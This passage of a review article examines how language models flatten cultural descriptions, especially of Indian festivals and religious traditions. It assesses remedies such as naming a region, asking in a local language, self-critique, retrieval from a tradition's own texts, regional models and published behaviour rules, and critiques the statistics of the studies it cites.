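The framework also includes a list of cultural topics, which Dev and colleagues describe as illustrative. They compiled it from existing benchmarks and academic literature and expanded it with suggestions from a language model, and some of the paper's authors reviewed it. Communities did not draw up the list, and its categories can settle questions that those communities dispute. Yoga, for example, could go under sports, rituals or religious beliefs, and test designers who filed it under sports would have little reason to check what a model says about liberation.

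It is also unclear whether researchers can measure the capabilities separately. Uzor and colleagues scored written answers for both epistemic fidelity and representational richness, and every answer got the same score on both. They argue, reasonably, that a false answer can't be rich. But a true answer can be thin, as "Diwali is a Hindu festival of lights" is, and if the two scores always match, they can't be used to detect flattening in an otherwise accurate reply.

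## Ways to correct the defaults

A user can change a model's default by adding a few words to a question. Developers can also have the model revise its draft, give it texts to consult, or train it on different data, but these methods take more work and aren't always more effective.

### Naming the place and using its language

Naming a culture is the easiest remedy, and it works well for facts. The phrase "In the culture of" almost completely corrected ChatGPT's lists of holidays and books, and hints about the region or tradition improved answers about village customs. For a festival, the country alone is often too broad. A user can instead name the region and ask about variation that a short answer tends to leave out, as in "How do families in Chennai celebrate Deepavali, and what differs between communities?"

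Naming the country does less to change how a model describes a practice. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) repeated the earlier experiment on writing suggestions with 115 Indian participants and added an Indian model, Sarvam-M. Without any instruction, Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali as the writer's favourite festival, but 92 per cent of its first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, the model suggested a barbecue, a custom associated with the American Fourth of July.

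The researchers then told Sarvam-M that it was helping an Indian user. All its first suggestions became Indian, but it still produced phrases such as "spices that tell a story". On a scale where 1 means identical, the essays' average similarity to unaided Indian writing was 0.578 with the instruction, 0.575 without it and 0.559 with GPT-4o. The instruction changed which dishes or festivals the model named far more than how it described them.

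Asking in the local language has had mixed results. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Masked Advantage* that a local language may bring out more local knowledge, but that models are usually less fluent in it. To separate these effects, they gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in English and in 13 other languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Telugu. Some questions concerned the local culture, and others needed no cultural knowledge.

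They estimated each model's ability $\theta$ in each language and the difficulty $b$ of each question, using the formula

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Models' average ability on general questions was 1.22 lower in Telugu and Nepali than in English, but on cultural questions it was only 0.27 lower. A model that answered 60 per cent of questions correctly in English would therefore answer about 31 per cent of the general questions and about 53 per cent of the cultural ones correctly in these languages. The researchers attribute the 0.95 difference between the two gaps to better access to cultural knowledge. This difference favoured the local language in 98 per cent of the combinations of model and language.

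The direction of translation could produce the same pattern. The general questions come from a test first written in English. The cultural ones come from local-language sources, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated the cultural ones into English. If translated questions are slightly harder, English has an advantage on the general questions and the local language has one on the cultural questions. Native speakers removed poor translations, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

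Overall, models did better on cultural questions in Chinese and French than in English. English did better on average for the groups that included Bengali, Greek, Telugu and Nepali, while the results for Hindi's group were nearly even.

### Having the model revise its draft

Models can also check their own writing before anyone reads it. Wan and colleagues tested this on 500 of their interview prompts. GPT-4o first wrote ten guidelines for fair interviews, such as not treating a ceremony as strange and asking whether a tradition varies by region. The researchers then used the guidelines in four ways:

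- **Guidelines only:** the model received them along with the request.
- **Self-critique:** the model wrote a script, looked for problems in it and rewrote it.
- **Two agents:** one copy of the model criticised the script against the guidelines, and another rewrote it.
- **Planning:** the model reviewed the script for up to three rounds. Each time it either accepted the script or wrote a criticism, a plan for changes and a new version.

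Self-critique cut the gap between the United States and the other nine countries by an average of 61 per cent across five models, and the two-agent method cut it by 63 per cent. Judging from the paper's figures, the guidelines alone cut it by about 52 per cent, so the simplest method achieved most of the improvement. For Llama, the guidelines alone did better than the two-agent method. The researchers report planning results only for GPT-4o, because Qwen often left out parts of the required output.

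| Method, with GPT-4o | Outsider share, United States | Outsider share, average of the other nine | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% | 60.6% | 60.6 |
| Guidelines only | 48.8% | 85.7% | 36.9 |
| Self-critique | 71.7% | 84.4% | 12.7 |
| Two agents | 65.9% | 87.4% | 21.5 |
| Planning | 80.4% | 92.9% | 12.5 |

The paper gives the first gap as 56.3, which doesn't match its country figures. By its calculation, planning cut the gap by 78 per cent. The ranking of the methods is uncertain in any case, because each American percentage comes from at most 50 scripts and has a margin of error of about 13 points. Planning's lead over self-critique is far too small to show that planning works better.

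The gap closed because the interviewers became outsiders nearly everywhere, including in the other nine countries, where the outsider share also rose, from 61 to 93 per cent. This result follows partly from the planning method's design, which treated an insider's position as a fault to correct. A reader in Zambia who found the original interviews distant would probably find the revised ones at least as distant.

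An equal stance therefore doesn't by itself make an account better, but some revisions were better for other reasons. In one interview about Japan, the critic had Qwen add questions on whether people celebrate Obon in every region and how the festival has changed. It also replaced a question about values in "your culture" with one about "your community". An American interview about Thanksgiving gained questions about differences between communities and criticism of the holiday. These changes reduce flattening, which the outsider share doesn't measure. A developer could keep the instruction to ask about variation and drop the one to sound like an outsider.

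### Consulting a tradition's own texts

A model can also search a chosen collection of texts and use the passages it finds to write an answer. This method, called retrieval, can correct factual errors and show readers where a claim comes from. It didn't help with stance in a preliminary test by Wan and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o the five most relevant documents from Wikipedia or Reddit before it wrote each interview.

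In an early example, *Ancient Wisdom, Modern Tools* (Mandikal, 2024) used retrieval to help GPT-4 Turbo answer questions about the Hindu philosophy of Advaita Vedanta. Mandikal transcribed more than 750 hours of talks by the monk Swami Sarvapriyananda at the Vedanta Society of New York. A program divided the text into about 25,000 passages and gave GPT-4 Turbo the most relevant ones with each question. Evaluators preferred the answers with retrieval 81 per cent of the time.

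Searching by meaning alone sometimes confused Sanskrit terms, so Mandikal also tested a search that ranked passages by a weighted score:

$$S = 0.2\,m + 0.8\,k$$

Here $m$ is a passage's similarity in meaning to the question, and $k$ is its similarity to the question's keywords. On 25 questions, this search and a step that adjusted passage length raised the correctness rating from 0.61 to 0.86 out of 1. Some errors remained, including cases where the model based a false answer on a phrase in a retrieved passage.

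The three specialists who rated the answers were closely associated with the Vedanta Society of New York, the source of the talks. They could judge whether an answer was faithful to the Society's teaching, but a follower of Dvaita, a school that teaches that God and the self are distinct, might reject a faithful answer. Mandikal acknowledges that the collection covers one philosophy as one teacher presents it.

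*Viveka-Insight* (Maharaj, 2026) applies retrieval to the works of Swami Vivekananda, in nine English volumes and ten Bengali ones that are not translations of each other. A model labelled each paragraph in English with concepts such as "renunciation", so that a question in one language could find passages in the other. Human annotators accepted 68 per cent of a sample of the labels on English paragraphs but only 54 per cent on Bengali ones, so the system is weakest on the Bengali writing it was meant to make more accessible.

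The system cites the paragraphs that support its claims, so readers can check them. It also translates modern questions into older concepts, such as by treating smartphone addiction as a matter of attachment and control of the mind. This translation is an interpretation, and a citation can't show whether Vivekananda would have agreed with it. The choice of author also matters, because Vivekananda left postures out of his teaching. An answer about yoga based only on his works could be faithful to them and still omit most of what happens in a yoga class.

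### Retrieval at a larger scale

*Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes an Islamic assistant that has handled more than 140,000 conversations since 2023. Its model, currently a version of Gemini, can search the Qur'an, commentaries on it, collections of hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did) and an encyclopedia of Islamic law. It can make up to ten searches before it answers. The developers wanted to prevent errors such as ChatGPT's advice in 2025 to wash the knees before prayer, which no school of Islamic law recommends.

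Ansari came first on a public test of Islamic knowledge with 94.2 per cent, just ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 93.8. On a separate test of legal reasoning, 21.4 per cent of its answers contained fabrications, about the same as GPT-5's 21.3 per cent and slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 19.2 per cent. It challenged false premises in questions 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for GPT-5. Neither comparison tests the same Gemini model without Ansari's sources and instructions, so the effect of retrieval itself is unclear.

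The developers also report no fabrications in 34 answers that people rated during Ramadan. But a system that fabricated something in 8 per cent of its answers would still have about a one in 17 chance of showing no fabrications in a sample this small. Retrieval from religious texts can't supply everything a believer needs to know. Users complained that Ansari gave the previous year's dates for Ramadan, and a calendar tool would fix that mistake more reliably than adding more texts.

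Ansari's written instructions place it in the Sunni tradition and tell it to present the main positions fairly where scholars disagree. In the knowledge test, its answers still leaned towards the Shafi'i school, one of the four main Sunni schools of law. Kadous and colleagues describe the instructions as being as much theological as technical. They publish them, so a Shia user can at least find out that the assistant was built to explain Sunni Islam.

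### Collecting what the web leaves out

Retrieval and training both need material about the culture. The dataset *DIWALI* lists 8,817 items specific to Indian culture, in 17 categories, from all 36 states and union territories. Food has the most entries (1,419), followed by dance forms (1,105). The researchers gathered the items with GPT-4o and web searches, mainly from Wikipedia and government and tourism sites, and one researcher checked every item by hand.

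These sources make the list large but affect what it contains. Tourism offices describe what they want visitors to see, and a village rite without a web page is unlikely to appear. An earlier dataset, DOSA, has only 615 items, but they were chosen by 260 people in 19 Indian states who know the customs.

The researchers used DIWALI to test models rather than train them. Seven small models rewrote American maths problems for Indian readers, and a program calculated the share of each model's replacements that appeared in DIWALI. Five people from different parts of India then rated samples of the rewritten problems for cultural relevance from 0 to 5.

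Matching a list of Indian words is a poor test of whether a text suits Indian readers. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest share of exact matches, at 93 per cent, but the lowest human rating, at 0.75. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest human rating, at 2.68, with 61 per cent exact matches. Model judges gave higher ratings than people did, with averages between about 2.7 and 3.6.

In one maths problem about an eating contest, a model replaced fruit roll-ups, a sweet that comes in a long strip, with jam-filled parathas, a kind of flatbread. The contestants still "unroll" them and eat one that is 24 parathas long. In another problem, a man who sold DVDs on a Tuesday became Rohan, who sells CDs on Diwali. The researchers object that selling CDs has no meaningful connection with the festival. That is a little harsh for a maths problem, since shops do sell things at Diwali, but replacing the day's name adds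 nothing about how people celebrate.

Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation*, propose starting with speech instead of websites. They built two applications from recordings of rural speakers of Kannada, a language of southern India. One searches a community radio archive, and the other answers questions about growing sandalwood and plays the parts of the recordings that contain the answer. This approach could preserve knowledge that people pass on by word of mouth, and listeners hear it in the speaker's own dialect. The paper offers little evidence that such recordings improve a model's general answers.

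### Models built for a region

Several countries have paid for their own models. Agarwal and colleagues compared six models built for India with six global ones, including those that some of the Indian models were based on. Comparing an Indian model with its original is a good way to isolate the effect of regional training, because the two versions are the same size and have the same starting point.

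Sarvam-M, a retrained version of Mistral 3.1, had an accuracy of 35 per cent on 29 questions about Indian etiquette, compared with 61 per cent for Mistral. When asked whether it is acceptable in India to pass the salt using only the left hand, Mistral correctly answered no and Sarvam-M answered yes. On 46 questions about Indian customs, three of four retrained models did worse than the original models and one did slightly better.

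The largest drops are convincing, but the smallest are not, because the researchers asked each of the 46 questions about customs 120 times and treated the repeats as separate evidence. They therefore report Sarvam-M's fall from 81 to 79 per cent as statistically significant, although it is equivalent to about one question.

The paper's most striking claim is that Americans are closer to Indian values than any of the Indian models are. This claim is based on placing models on a map of survey answers, and other researchers have shown that such positions shift a lot when the wording changes. The finding that regional training didn't reliably add cultural knowledge is better supported.

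Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. Three of the Indian models learned to follow instructions partly from English examples machine-translated into Indian languages. A model trained this way can learn to write Hindi while learning to answer questions Americans would ask. The researchers think the small amount of regional training can't outweigh pretraining on mostly Western text, but they did not test this.

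Evidence from 2026 on regional models is mixed. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), none of three regional models beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at matching people's values when the questions were in the third person. In Hindi, the Indian model Airavata scored 0.031, almost the same as Claude (0.032) but well below GPT-5.4 (0.093) and Gemini (0.108). The Arabic model Jais-2 scored below zero. All three are small, so the comparison is more useful for choosing a model than for judging regional training.

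Zhang and colleagues found that models from China, the United Arab Emirates and France improved more than other models did when questions about their home culture were asked in the home language. But this measure compares each model with its own performance in English, so it doesn't show that a Chinese model knows more about China than Gemini does.

### Rules for general assistants

Most people will keep using general assistants, whose developers publish rules for how they should behave. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should fairly describe the significant views on a disputed topic, especially those backed by reliable evidence. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and be wary of flattening the world's diversity.

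These rules suit the disputes about yoga quite well, because a model can state the history of the postures firmly and attribute claims about ownership to the people who make them. The rules help less when a model doesn't detect a dispute. Someone who asks "What is Diwali?" hasn't raised a contested question, and a model that gives only the story of Rama's return may not treat it as one side of a dispute.

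Ansari provides some evidence that written rules can change an assistant's behaviour. A one-page instruction raised its score from 0.48 to 0.84 on a test of whether assistants hold an appropriate position under pressure from a user. The test did not measure how assistants describe cultures, and one of Ansari's developers helped create it. The result also means that a badly chosen instruction could do a lot of damage.

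### More detail, and who supplies it

Several remedies add cultural detail, but this can also add stereotypes. Veselovsky and colleagues found that naming a culture made a model's stories more alike, and Sarvam-M wrote about Indian food in clichés once the user was identified as Indian. A model given only the word "India" will tend to produce whatever is most typical of India in its training text.

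This trade-off isn't inevitable. In the Indian story study, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the most culture-specific items of the six models and had the smallest share of mistakes in them. Local detail also differs from a collection of national symbols. "Bengalis put 14 lamps around the house on the night before Kali Puja" is more specific and much less clichéd than "Indians celebrate with colourful lights". Naming a region and asking how customs differ within it is therefore more promising than simply naming the country, although nobody seems to have tested the two against each other.

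Someone still has to decide which details are right. A temple trust, a state tourism office and a Dalit-Bahujan group would each write a different entry for Diwali, and all three could claim to speak for people who celebrate it. Choosing experts doesn't avoid the problem, because education and internet access affect who becomes one. The five people who rated the DIWALI adaptations came from five different parts of India, but all were research students.

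Agarwal and colleagues discuss three ways for a model to represent people who disagree. It can include the range of views in every answer, follow whichever view the user asks for, or vary its answers in proportion to how many people hold each view. The third is a poor choice for festivals because most users see only one reply and would get only one account. Several accounts serve a newcomer better, while a Bengali user planning Kali Puja needs a model that can follow one tradition closely.

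They also want local universities and civil-society groups to look after collections of cultural knowledge and decide who may use them. This would give communities more control than a one-off survey does, though the people who run a collection would still have to choose between rival accounts. Communities could also refuse to include some practices. Many Indians in the Google survey said some parts of their culture should never appear in AI tools, and for a private rite the right correction may be to leave it out. But a community can't easily remove descriptions that outsiders have already put on the web.
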